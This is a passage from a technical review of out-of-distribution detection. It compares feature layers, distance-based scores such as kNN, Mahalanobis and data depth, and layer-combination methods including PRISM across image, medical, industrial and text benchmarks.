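| ViT-B, layer 12 | 78.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 71.6 |

The block output was the worst choice in both networks. In MiT-B2, it scored about 27 points below the next-worst of the four choices, a much larger gap than the one between stages 3 and 4 in either convolutional network. Two researchers who both report using "the last layer" could therefore get very different results.

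Part of this gap may still be an effect of depth. In these networks, each layer computes its queries, keys and values from the previous block's output, after a normalisation step. With $u$ for this normalised vector, the three are

$$q = W_Q u, \qquad k = W_K u, \qquad v = W_V u$$

plus constant offsets. The keys of layer 12 are thus a linear transformation of what comes out of layer 11, and they omit the processing in layer 12 itself. A comparison with the normalised output of layer 11 would show whether the keys have an advantage of their own or the last block simply makes the features worse.

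The choice between queries, keys and values should hardly affect the Mahalanobis score, which stays the same under any invertible linear transformation. If $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are all invertible, the three vectors would give the same score, apart from numerical error and any shrinkage of the covariance. This is only a prediction, because Galesso and colleagues didn't test the Mahalanobis score. The kNN and KDE scores can change under such transformations, and the AP of the nearest-neighbour detector ranged from 77.7% to 85.4% across the three vectors of ViT-B.

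Scaling vectors to length 1 also affects kNN. Sun and colleagues found that it helped greatly on ImageNet. With a ViT-B on RoadAnomaly, however, Euclidean distance on unscaled vectors had an AP of 85.83%, compared with 80.71% for cosine similarity, which ignores length. The lengths seem to contain useful information in this network.

#### Why transformer features suited nearest neighbours

Galesso and colleagues suspected that the attention heads were one reason for the transformers' better results. A transformer has several attention heads, each of which produces its own group of features. They retrained a small vision transformer, ViT-S, with different numbers of heads but the same total number of features. AP rose from 45% with one head to 80% with six. The network also became better at labelling ordinary pixels, so some of the gain may come from generally better features.

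A matching test on ConvNeXt-T is more convincing. Splitting its features into three independently computed groups raised AP from 31% to 44%, while its accuracy at labelling pixels stayed almost the same. With six groups, AP fell back to 34%. How a network organises its features can therefore change kNN performance even when the layer and total dimension stay the same.

The choice of network can also change which detector is better. On StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street scenes, a score based on the class outputs had an AP of 23.87% with ResNet50, against 15.30% for the nearest-neighbour score. With ViT-S, the nearest-neighbour score was better, at 45.69% against 18.16%.

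Galesso and colleagues chose their features using RoadAnomaly, so their results on that dataset may be slightly inflated. A version that added the class-output score to the nearest-neighbour score had the highest AP, 88.9%, of the methods they compared on a related benchmark. It did less well on small obstacles in the road, with 72.70% against 85.55% for the best method trained without OOD examples. They attribute this to the coarse grid of transformer tokens. Moving the detector to an earlier layer would give a finer grid in a convolutional network, but not in a standard vision transformer, where the grid is the same at every layer.

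#### A trained classifier on intermediate features

Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also take intermediate features from a segmentation network, but they use a different kind of score. They paste objects from another dataset into training images and train a classifier to distinguish the features of these objects from ordinary ones. If both kinds are equally likely, the classifier's odds estimate a likelihood ratio:

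$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)} = \frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid z)}{P(\text{ID}\mid z)}$$

KDE estimates only the denominator on the left. The classifier can learn which directions separate the pasted objects from the background, even if those directions make little difference to overall distance. A layer that suits this classifier might therefore work poorly for kNN or KDE. Over five benchmarks, the classifier had an average false positive rate of 2.5% and an average precision of 90.91%, so the features it uses contain a strong OOD signal. We can't tell from these results whether a distance score could find that signal without OOD examples.

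### Evidence for the final layer

The broadest comparison of vision transformers, *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025), covers seven families of pretrained vision networks. They include transformers trained on labelled images, three models trained on images alone (DINOv2, MAE and MoCo v3), and three trained on images paired with text (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder). With ImageNet as ID data and four other photograph collections as OOD data, most networks detected OOD images best at or near the final layer, which is the usual default.

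Exceptions included DINOv2, which had a lower FPR95 at its third layer, and a convolutional version of CLIP, which showed some gains at early layers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues conclude that using a single intermediate layer gives at best a small and inconsistent improvement.

Their experiment doesn't measure distance to training features, however. It uses the network's confidence in a class. For CLIP, which maps images and text into one shared space, the researchers write a short description of each ID class and compare the image with all of them. With $I_\ell(x)$ for the image's vector at layer $\ell$ and $T_j$ for the vector of the $j$-th description, the score is

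$$S_\ell(x) = \max_j \frac{\exp\big(\cos(I_\ell(x), T_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(I_\ell(x), T_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here a high score means a familiar image, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the score favours the closest description. They compute $I_\ell(x)$ at an earlier layer by passing that layer's features through the projection that CLIP learned for its final layer. For networks with a classification head, they reuse that head in the same way.

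This probably puts earlier layers at a disadvantage, because the head was trained on the final block's output. If the final block only rotated the features, the Mahalanobis and kNN scores would be the same before and after it, but the head would work only after it. Meza De la Jara and colleagues report that early layers of the supervised networks gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes. That would be expected of a head applied to features it wasn't trained on, whether or not those features separate ID from OOD images.

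The handicap is worse for the convolutional version of CLIP. Its layers have different numbers of features, so they first apply a random projection to give the features the right dimension, citing a theorem that random projections roughly preserve distances between points. Preserving distances would help a nearest-neighbour detector, which compares images with other images. But the projection doesn't keep an image close to the description of its class, because they apply it only to the image vectors.

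*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) avoids this problem because its scores compare an input with training features and need no classification head. The paper is mainly about text, but it includes a smaller experiment on a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR. The last layer was again the best in most cases, and combining layers brought no improvement, so reused heads alone do not explain the preference for late layers. In both studies, though, the OOD images probably differed from the training images mostly in subject. Neither study tested small artefacts like those that Anthony and Kamnitsas pasted onto chest X-rays.

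### Choosing several layers by entropy

Although single intermediate layers did poorly, averaging their scores with the final layer's often helped. Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the layers without OOD data or class labels, in four steps:

1. List the possible sets of up to five layers, always including the last. A 12-layer network has 562 such sets.
2. For each set, average the layers' confidence scores for a sample of ID images.
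3. Sort the averaged scores into bins and compute the entropy of the resulting histogram, $H = -\sum_b p_b\log p_b$, where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$.
4. Use the set with the lowest entropy.

Entropy is low when most images fall into a few bins. With four bins, $H$ is 1.39 if the images are spread evenly and 0.33 if 90% are in one bin and 10% in another. The idea is that OOD images will stand out if ID images all get similar scores.

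The table shows the results for four CLIP networks with ImageNet as ID data. Each cell gives the FPR95 in per cent for the last layer, then for the selected layers.

| CLIP network | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 33.85 / 12.02 | 40.99 / 28.98 | 46.71 / 35.69 | 60.90 / 39.36 | 45.61 / 29.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.67 / 15.98 | 37.41 / 45.58 | 43.67 / 35.71 | 57.34 / 25.51 | 42.27 / 30.70 |
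| ResNet-50x4 | 44.00 / 41.79 | 35.13 / 31.83 | 44.30 / 40.46 | 57.22 / 52.38 | 45.16 / 41.61 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24.91 / 25.15 | 29.58 / 29.21 | 35.51 / 35.02 | 58.65 / 58.99 | 37.16 / 37.09 |

The two smaller transformers gained 12 to 17 points on average, while the largest hardly changed. ViT-L/14 was the best of the four networks with the last layer alone, but ViT-B/32 was best with selected layers. The choice of layers can therefore change the ranking of both networks and detectors.

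The gains also depend on the OOD data. On ViT-B/16, the selected layers cut the error on textures by more than half but raised it on SUN. In the results of Meza De la Jara and colleagues, the error fell further on textures than on either set of scenes in three of the four networks. This doesn't fit their suggestion that scene images benefit most because early layers retain information about layout and background.

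On near-OOD data, ViT-B/16's average AUROC rose from 68.12% to 75.71%. In the bounding-box experiment on CIFAR-100, by contrast, adding layers harmed near-OOD detection. The two detectors combine layers differently. The CLIP method averages one score per layer, so a layer with many features can't outweigh the others.

#### What low entropy measures

Low entropy describes only the ID scores, so a layer that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of zero and an AUROC of 50%. Requiring every set to include the final layer reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Still, sets with lower entropy tended to have a lower FPR95 on both smaller transformers, so the criterion had some value there.

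Selecting layers by the entropy criterion may not work much better than selecting them at random. When Meza De la Jara and colleagues compared selection methods for ViT-B/16, random selection did about as well on average as the informed methods. Its results varied more, so the main benefit of the entropy criterion may be avoiding bad sets of layers.

The best sets also differed between ID datasets. Of the 50 best sets for ImageNet, only four were among the 50 best for Pascal-VOC, a smaller collection of object photographs. Meza De la Jara and colleagues conclude that no fixed set works across datasets. But those four sets had an average FPR95 of 30.0%, against 28.8% for sets selected separately for each dataset with the entropy criterion. A fixed set would therefore have performed almost as well here, although finding it would have required the OOD test data.

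#### Why averaging can help

Meza De la Jara and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, part of which can't be right. They claim that averaging makes the expected gap between ID and OOD scores larger than it is at any single layer. But the gap in the average score is just the average of the layers' gaps:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\bar S]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[\bar S] = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[S_\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[S_\ell]\Big)$$

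An average can't exceed its largest member, so the claim is false for every set of layers.

The other half of their explanation, that averaging reduces random variation, is sound and would be enough on its own. Suppose the scores at each of two layers are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the ID and OOD means are 1 apart. Each layer alone has an AUROC of 76%. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging the scores keeps the same gap between the means but reduces the standard deviation to 0.71, which raises the AUROC to 84%. The AUROC stays at 76% if the errors are identical.

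This explains why diversity between layers matters. In CLIP, the similarity between two layers' features falls quickly with the distance between them, while supervised networks have more redundant layers. CLIP's smaller transformers also tend to predict the same class at many depths, even though the features differ. The supervised transformers gained almost nothing from averaging, but redundancy may not be the whole reason. Their early layers also had nearly uniform class probabilities, which a reused head might cause.

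### Layers of text classifiers

The evidence against using the last layer is stronger for text. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* covers more than 180 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in English, French, German and Spanish. The tasks include recognising emotions, sorting news by topic and identifying what a bank customer wants. The classifiers are versions of the transformers BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each ID dataset. The OOD texts come from other datasets in the same language.

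They computed three scores at every layer. The first was the Mahalanobis score with a separate covariance for each class. Many classes probably had too few examples to estimate a covariance reliably, since the models have 768 or more features and some of the datasets have dozens of classes.

The second was the largest cosine similarity between the new text and any training text. For vectors of length 1,

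$$\lVert \hat a-\hat b\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(a,b)$$

so the most similar training text is also the nearest one, and this score ranks texts exactly as kNN with $k = 1$ does.

The third was a form of data depth, which measures how central a point is within a cloud of points. It projects a class's training points and the new point onto many random directions. In each direction, it computes the share of training points on each side of the new point and keeps the smaller one. The depth is the average of these smaller shares. A point in the middle of the cloud gets a depth near 0.5, and a point outside the cloud in every direction gets 0.

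For models trained on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the researchers show how all three scores performed at every layer on different OOD datasets. Performance varied widely with the layer, the pattern differed between OOD datasets, and the last layer was rarely the best.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over the whole benchmark. The logits are the raw class outputs that come after the last layer.

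| Features | Mahalanobis | Cosine similarity | Data depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 71 | 81 | 73 |
| Last layer | 92 | 92 | 66 |
| Oracle layer | 95 | 97 | 90 |

The last layer was a very poor choice for data depth, 24 points below the oracle. For the other two scores, it was only 3 and 5 points below, partly because there was little room for improvement. The best layer still closed more than a third of the Mahalanobis score's gap to a perfect AUROC and more than half of the cosine score's.

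The oracle figures are also optimistic, because they come from picking the best of several layers on the test data. So although the last layer is rarely the best, it may still usually be good enough for a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score. If it were slightly worse than several other layers on every dataset, it would never be the best, but using it would reduce detection performance only slightly.

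It is less clear why data depth does so badly at the last layer. Random projections mostly reflect the directions in which the features vary most, so depth is likely to miss departures in directions with little variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of the OOD signal in such directions in one image classifier. But cosine similarity doesn't magnify those directions either, and it reached 92% at the same layer.

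These results come from models with at most 24 layers, fine-tuned to classify texts. They may not hold for large generative language models, which learn to predict the next word and have no classes for their final-layer features to cluster around. A layer sweep on such a model would also need a Mahalanobis score that doesn't use class means, or another way to group the training texts.

### The order of scores from layer to layer

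On the text benchmark, the ranking of the scores depended on where in the network they were computed. Mahalanobis tied for first at the last layer but came last at the logits, while data depth rose from a distant third to second. Cosine similarity was best or joint best in both places, and also best when each score used its oracle layer.

Moving to the logits changes the depth, but it also reduces the feature vector from hundreds of numbers to one per class, which can be as few as two. The change in order may therefore have more to do with dimension than with what the network has computed by that point. Comparing two hidden layers would be more informative, but the study reports averages only for the last layer and the logits, with curves for the layers in between.

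The ranking of detection scores at a given layer also depends on the training and OOD data. At the logits, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 85% on the English datasets, compared with 73% for data depth. On the French datasets, data depth had 74% and cosine similarity 64%.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues found a smaller reversal among confidence scores when they compared the largest class output with the variance of the class probabilities on CLIP's ViT-B/32. The largest output had the lower FPR95 at the last layer (68.39% against 68.91%), but the variance had the lower FPR95 with selected layers (66.59% against 68.06%). The largest output had the higher AUROC in both cases, so the ranking changed only on FPR95.

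### Learning what a normal sequence of scores looks like

Since no layer was best for every OOD dataset, the text researchers looked for a way to use all of them without OOD examples. An earlier detector for text, TRUSTED by Colombo and colleagues (2022), merges the layers' features into one vector and then applies data depth to it. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* instead keeps each layer's score and looks for unusual patterns among them:

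1. Compute the chosen score at every layer for the training texts, separately for each class.
2. Collect each text's scores for one class into a list with one number per layer.
3. Train an ordinary anomaly detector on these lists for each class.
4. For a new text, compute the same lists, measure how unusual each one is for its class, and keep the lowest result.
5. Flag the text if even this lowest result is above the threshold.

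The last two steps are there because an ID text needs to look normal for only one class. A text's distances can also form an unusual pattern across layers when their average is normal. For example, if training texts of one class always have small distances at layer 3 and large ones at layer 9, a text with the reverse pattern could be unusual despite having a normal average.

One of the anomaly detectors is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features and treats a point as anomalous if it ends up alone after only a few splits. The researchers also reused data depth as a detector on the lists. The table compares these methods with simpler ways of combining layers, again by average AUROC in per cent.

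| Method | Mahalanobis | Cosine similarity | Data depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 92 | 92 | 66 |
| Merge features, then score | 80 | 93 | 74 |
| Average the layers' scores | 74 | 93 | 84 |
| Isolation forest on the scores | 94 | 94 | 89 |
| Data depth on the scores | 81 | 99 | 82 |
| Oracle layer | 95 | 97 | 90 |

A plain average reduced the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by 18 points. One likely reason is that plain averaging doesn't standardise each layer's scores first, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did. The isolation forest doesn't need this step because it splits each layer's scores separately, so their scale doesn't matter. The forest came within 1 to 3 points of the oracle for all three scores.

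The ranking of the three scores also depends on how the detector combines scores. Cosine similarity is 19 points ahead of Mahalanobis when the detector averages the scores, but the two are level when an isolation forest combines them.

Cosine similarity's 99% is higher than the oracle's 97%. This is possible because several layers together can contain more information than the best single layer, but the result needs independent confirmation. A related version, which applies cosine similarity twice, had an AUROC of 100% on every pair of French datasets, while a simple average of the same scores had 89%. Overlap between the stored texts and the ID test texts could produce such results, because a test text that is also stored is its own nearest neighbour. There is no direct sign that this happened, but the isolation forest's 94% is a safer estimate of what combining the layers can achieve.

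The researchers also examined which layers the forest relied on in a BERT model trained to recognise emotions in online comments. The most important layers differed between two OOD datasets, and the last layer was not the most important for either. This agrees with the SST-2 results, though a layer's importance to the forest is not the same as its accuracy when used alone.

Combining all layers adds at most about 6 milliseconds per text. Memory is a bigger concern for the Mahalanobis score, which needs a covariance matrix for every class at every layer. With 12 layers, 768 features and 150 classes, that makes 1,800 matrices with more than 530 million distinct entries. If all classes shared one covariance matrix at each layer, the score would need only 12 matrices.

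## Combining layers, and what cross-domain benchmarks show

A detector's developer usually can't know which OOD inputs it will receive or which layer will detect them best. Using several layers avoids relying on a single one, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each. Some methods compute a score at each layer and combine the scores, while others join the layers' features and compute a single score.

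### Weights fitted on OOD examples

Lee and colleagues' weighted sum of Mahalanobis scores needs both ID and OOD validation data for the logistic regression that sets its weights, as Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues explain in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025). With $M_\ell(x)$ for the score at layer $\ell$, $\alpha_\ell$ for its weight and $b$ for a constant, the regression models

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)\big)}$$

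A layer gets a large weight if its score separates the validation examples in a way that the other layers' scores don't. The weights therefore suit the OOD examples in the validation set, but may not suit other kinds. On chest X-rays, Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the best weights for detecting grey squares made white rings harder to detect.

### Converting scores to p-values

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, combine layers without OOD examples by turning every score into a p-value. This is the probability that an ID input would get a score at least as extreme. If 3% of ID inputs score at least as high as a new input, its p-value is 0.03, whatever the scale of the original score. The procedure has five steps:

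1. Reduce each feature map to one number, such as its maximum.
2. Compare this number with the same channel's values on training images of one class, which gives a p-value for the channel.
3. Merge the p-values of all channels in a layer, and compare the result with training images again to get a p-value for the layer.
4. Merge the layers' p-values into one statistic.
5. Compare this statistic with its values on held-out ID images of the class, which gives the final p-value.

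Their detector uses Simes's method to merge channels and Fisher's method to merge layers. For $m$ p-values $q_1,\dots,q_m$, with $q_{(i)}$ the $i$-th smallest, the two statistics are

$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log q_i, \qquad S = \min_i \frac{m}{i}\,q_{(i)}$$

A high $F$ or a low $S$ is evidence that the input is OOD. Suppose a network has four layers whose p-values are independent for ID inputs. If all four p-values are 0.1, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.02 and Simes's gives 0.10. If one is 0.01 and the other three are 0.5, Fisher's gives 0.10 and Simes's gives 0.04. Fisher's method is thus better at detecting weak evidence spread over many layers, and Simes's is better at detecting strong evidence from one layer.

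Adding uninformative layers weakens both methods. With eleven layers at p = 0.5 instead of three, the combined p-values rise to 0.44 for Fisher's and 0.12 for Simes's. A detector that combines many layers with Fisher's method could therefore miss an artefact that appears at only one depth.

The layers' p-values are not independent, because each layer computes its output from the one before. The final step allows for this, since the held-out ID images have the same dependence between layers. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector should wrongly flag at most 5% of ID inputs, as long as the network never trained on the held-out images. This would also solve the false-alarm problem of the multi-branch Mahalanobis detector, whose four thresholds could together reject up to 20% of ID scans.

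The guaranteed limit on wrongly flagged in-distribution inputs holds if the detector flags an input only when it looks anomalous for every class. Checking only the predicted class is simpler but loosens the limit, because the prediction may be wrong. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, the limit rises from 5% to 9.75%.

The guarantee covers only ID inputs, not the number of OOD inputs the detector will catch. Haroush and colleagues report that using several layers improved accuracy by 50% on average over single-layer versions. They used simple channel statistics, so Mahalanobis or kNN scores might not gain as much from using several layers.

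### Mixing features before scoring

In *X-Mahalanobis*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine features from several transformer layers, weighted by calculated importance, and compute one Mahalanobis score from the result. They report that this improves detection with both pretrained and fine-tuned transformers, on balanced and long-tailed data.

Adding features across layers is practical in a standard vision transformer because every block outputs the same number. A weighted sum of 12 layers with 768 features each still has 768 features, whereas joining the layers end to end gives 9,216 and a covariance matrix with about 144 times as many distinct entries. However, if an OOD input raises a feature at one layer and lowers the matching feature at another, the two changes can largely cancel in the sum, while the joined vector keeps both.

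### PRISM

PRISM, the detector that Krumpl and colleagues proposed in 2026, joins the layers end to end and then reduces the number of dimensions. It needs no OOD examples:

1. Average each layer's output over positions or tokens, and scale the resulting vector to length 1.
2. Join these vectors into one. The four stages of a ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 features, so the joined vector has 960.
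3. Use principal component analysis on the training data to find the 512 directions in which the joined vectors vary most.
4. Split a new input's departure from the training mean into a part $u$ along these directions and a remainder $r$.
5. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of $u$ to the nearest class mean, and multiply it by the squared length of $r$.

With $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma$ now estimated from the 512 projected features, the anomaly score is

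$$s(x) = \Big[\min_c\,(u-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu_c)\Big]\cdot\lVert r\rVert^2$$

The remainder covers the directions in which the training data vary least, where Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of the OOD signal. PRISM measures the remainder's length without dividing by variances, so it keeps some of this signal while avoiding the Mahalanobis score's instability.

Multiplying the two terms removes the need to choose a balance between them, since doubling the scale of either one doubles every input's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. However, a low value of one term can offset a high value of the other. For example, an input with half the usual remainder would need twice the usual Mahalanobis distance just to reach the usual score.

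### Ten tasks in three domains

Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other detectors on ten ID datasets:

- **Natural images:** CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k (the usual 1,000-class ImageNet).
- **Medical images:** the three tasks of *OpenMIBOOD*. In MIDOG the network classifies cells in stained tissue, in PhaKIR it identifies surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and in OASIS-3 it separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease.
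- **Industrial images:** four tasks from *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images taken under controlled conditions. The tasks involve almonds, wheat, kernels and a wider range of food products. Its class boundaries are clear enough to keep ID and OOD images from overlapping.

They divided the OOD data into near, far and extreme groups and gave each group equal weight. For PhaKIR, the near-OOD data show other operations with different instruments, the far-OOD data show bowel polyps and eye surgery, and the extreme data include ordinary photographs and images of cells.

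The table gives the average AUROC in per cent. The kNN, Mahalanobis and Mahalanobis++ scores use the penultimate layer. "Weighted" is Lee and colleagues' multi-layer Mahalanobis score, the only one of the five with weights fitted on real OOD examples.

| ID data | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Weighted | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.49 | 88.66 | 91.08 | 91.79 | 94.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.87 | 63.83 | 80.53 | 78.24 | 86.62 |
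| ImageNet-1k | 85.64 | 89.83 | 89.88 | 54.41 | 89.96 |
| MIDOG | 76.17 | 78.14 | 80.72 | 96.87 | 91.99 |
| PhaKIR | 51.12 | 73.66 | 71.69 | 98.49 | 92.60 |
| OASIS-3 | 99.28 | 98.73 | 99.88 | 99.89 | 99.98 |
| Almond | 94.16 | 97.00 | 97.04 | 93.38 | 98.39 |
| Wheat | 88.82 | 98.64 | 98.79 | 98.44 | 99.56 |
| Kernels | 97.03 | 96.65 | 98.12 | 95.82 | 98.14 |
| Food-grade | 89.87 | 88.96 | 90.54 | 87.59 | 90.13 |

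### When fitted weights help and when they fail

The weighted sum beat the penultimate-layer Mahalanobis score on five tasks and did worse on the other five. It scored 25 points higher on PhaKIR and 14 higher on CIFAR-100, but 35 lower on ImageNet-1k, where it was barely better than chance.

The gain on PhaKIR has support from researchers with no detector of their own in the comparison. Gutbrod and colleagues had already tested 24 detectors on the medical tasks, with these AUROCs for PhaKIR:

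| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted multi-layer Mahalanobis | 97.11 | 98.50 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 76.48 | 51.47 |
| kNN, penultimate layer | 55.44 | 37.75 |

Krumpl and colleagues got almost the same figures with the same published network. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the result holds for other networks.

Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors on validation images from the same near-OOD datasets they used for testing. This probably helped the weighted sum on the near-OOD data. It can't explain the far-OOD result in the same way, because the tuning included no images of polyps or eye surgery.

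They also warn that the weighted sum's results may mislead because most of the medical OOD datasets come from different equipment, which changes basic features such as edges and colours. The weighted sum includes the early layers, where such changes are likely to show. On MIDOG, it almost perfectly separated cells from a different species, scanner and institution, but did much worse on a different cell type from the same species, scanner and institution. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on it to detect an unfamiliar disease, though it could use it to detect an unfamiliar scanner.

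The collapse on ImageNet-1k is harder to explain. A weighted sum can reproduce any single layer's score by giving every other layer a weight of zero. In a ResNet-50, the averaged output of the last block is the penultimate feature vector, so suitable weights should recover something close to the penultimate score's 89.83%. The regression didn't find such weights, either because the validation data differed too much from the test data or because the fit was poor. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the collapse to sensitivity to the validation data, but they don't rule out a poor fit.

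Results for this method also vary a lot between studies. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, Krumpl and colleagues report an AUROC of 84.75% for the weighted sum. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) reports 61.29%. On handwritten digits, the first study reports a lower AUROC than the second, 93.94% compared with 99.17%. Different weights on early and late layers could produce this pattern, although neither study publishes its weights for CIFAR-10.

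#### How the weights move

To test the effect of the validation data, Krumpl and colleagues used regression to fit weights for the four blocks of a ResNet on one OOD dataset at a time, then tested each set of weights on all the OOD datasets. The regression gave more weight to shallow blocks for some of the MIDOG datasets, middle blocks for PhaKIR and deeper blocks for ImageNet-1k.

These differences between tasks don't isolate the effect of the OOD data, because each task also has its own network and training images. The results within ImageNet-1k are more informative because the network stayed the same. The layer weights still changed depending on whether the validation set was NINCO or SSB-Hard, a set of classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's. Both count as near-OOD in this benchmark.

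However, fitted weights can exaggerate how far the best depth moves. If two blocks give similar scores, the regression can shift most of the weight from one to the other with little effect on the sum. Such a change is stronger evidence that the fit is unstable than that the useful signal has moved to a different depth.

### Which detector is best at a fixed layer

In the benchmark, the ranking of detectors can also change between tasks when the layer stays the same. At the penultimate layer, kNN beat Mahalanobis by 17 points on CIFAR-100 (80.87% against 63.83%) but lost by 22.5 points on PhaKIR (51.12% against 73.66%). Each scored higher on five of the ten tasks.

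Much of this disagreement again comes from kNN scaling vectors to length 1. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis++ reached 80.53%, almost the same as kNN. Mahalanobis++ beat kNN on eight of the ten tasks, and kNN led by less than half a point on each of the other two.

On PhaKIR, scaling seems to remove useful information about near-OOD images. The plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 76.5% on these images, compared with 56.5% for Mahalanobis++ and 55.4% for kNN. But on the far and extreme groups, Mahalanobis++ scored about 30 points higher than kNN, so scaling can't explain the whole difference between kNN and Mahalanobis on this task.

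Which score does better also depends on the network. With a ResNet-18 on the industrial tasks, Mahalanobis had an average AUROC of 95.31% and kNN 92.47%. With a compact transformer trained on the same tasks, kNN did slightly better, at 80.99% against 79.01% for Mahalanobis.

Guglielmo and Masana provide a test in which both detectors use exactly the same multi-layer features. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and computed one number at every layer, the energy of its activations:

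$$E_\ell(x) = -T\log\sum_i \exp\!\big(a_{\ell,i}(x)/T\big)$$

Here $a_{\ell,i}$ is the $i$-th activation at layer $\ell$ and $T$ is a temperature. They collected these numbers into one vector per image and applied Mahalanobis and kNN scores to it. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, with the usual energy score on the class outputs for comparison.

| OOD data | Mahalanobis on all layers' energies | kNN on all layers' energies | Energy of the class outputs |
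|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 66.03 | 83.69 | 86.36 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.03 | 86.50 | 88.80 |
| Places365 | 63.73 | 86.01 | 89.25 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.05 | 92.81 | 94.32 |
| SVHN | 94.25 | 89.64 | 91.79 |
| Textures | 93.32 | 87.46 | 89.47 |

Mahalanobis was better on digits, house numbers and textures, while kNN was better on the three sets of ordinary photographs. The network, layers and features were identical, so the change in ranking came only from the OOD data. Adding layers can also make detection worse, as the kNN score on all layers' energies did worse than the class outputs alone on every set.

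None of this evidence extends to KDE, which isn't among the 23 detectors in the cross-domain benchmark.

### Where PRISM gains and where it loses

PRISM had the best average AUROC over the three domains, at 93.92%, followed by Mahalanobis++ at 89.13%. Averages over near, far and extreme data hide large differences, so the next table splits three of the tasks into these groups, using averages calculated from the published results.

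| ID data and OOD group | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Weighted | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.8 | 58.8 | 74.1 | 61.4 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 81.5 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-100, extreme | 80.3 | 63.2 | 84.2 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| ImageNet-1k, near | 70.6 | 76.5 | 80.9 | 47.4 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-1k, far | 88.7 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 63.3 | 94.3 |
| ImageNet-1k, extreme | 97.6 | 99.3 | 96.4 | 52.6 | 99.5 |
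| PhaKIR, near | 55.4 | 76.5 | 56.5 | 97.1 | 85.4 |
| PhaKIR, far | 37.8 | 51.5 | 66.6 | 98.4 | 92.5 |
| PhaKIR, extreme | 60.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On natural images, PRISM improved detection of far and extreme data but not near-OOD data. Its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 was the same as that of Mahalanobis++ at the penultimate layer, and nearly 7 points below kNN's. On ImageNet-1k, it was almost 5 points below Mahalanobis++.

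PRISM's clearest weakness is on SSB-Hard. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC there was 68.82%, compared with 75.44% for Mahalanobis++ and 75.47% for the relative Mahalanobis score at the penultimate layer. The relative score is an input's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the overall training distribution, so that oddities common to all the training data count for less. With Swin-T, a small transformer, PRISM had an AUROC of 70.12% and Mahalanobis++ had 73.66%.

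Some mistakes on SSB-Hard are largely due to doubtful labels. For example, Krumpl and colleagues report that PRISM accepted a "cruise liner" as an ImageNet "ocean liner". But every detector was tested on the same images, so doubtful labels don't easily explain why PRISM did worse than simpler scores at the penultimate layer. A more likely reason is that the early layers respond to colours and textures that these images share with ImageNet, which dilutes the information about the class.

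The extreme data also have a large effect on the natural-image averages. Krumpl and colleagues added them to the original natural-image benchmark so that all three domains would have the same groups. For CIFAR-100, they are images of industrial products and of cells under a microscope. If we average only the near and far groups, PRISM's lead over kNN on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 5.8 points to 0.2, and PRISM falls 1.4 points behind Mahalanobis++ on ImageNet-1k. On PhaKIR, however, leaving out the extreme data increases PRISM's lead over both methods.

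#### Separating the layers from the scoring rule

PRISM changes both the layers and the scoring rule, so its lead over a penultimate-layer detector doesn't measure the effect of depth alone. An ablation helps separate the two effects. The averages below cover ImageNet-1k and the medical and industrial tasks.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++, penultimate layer | 88.37 | 39.44 |
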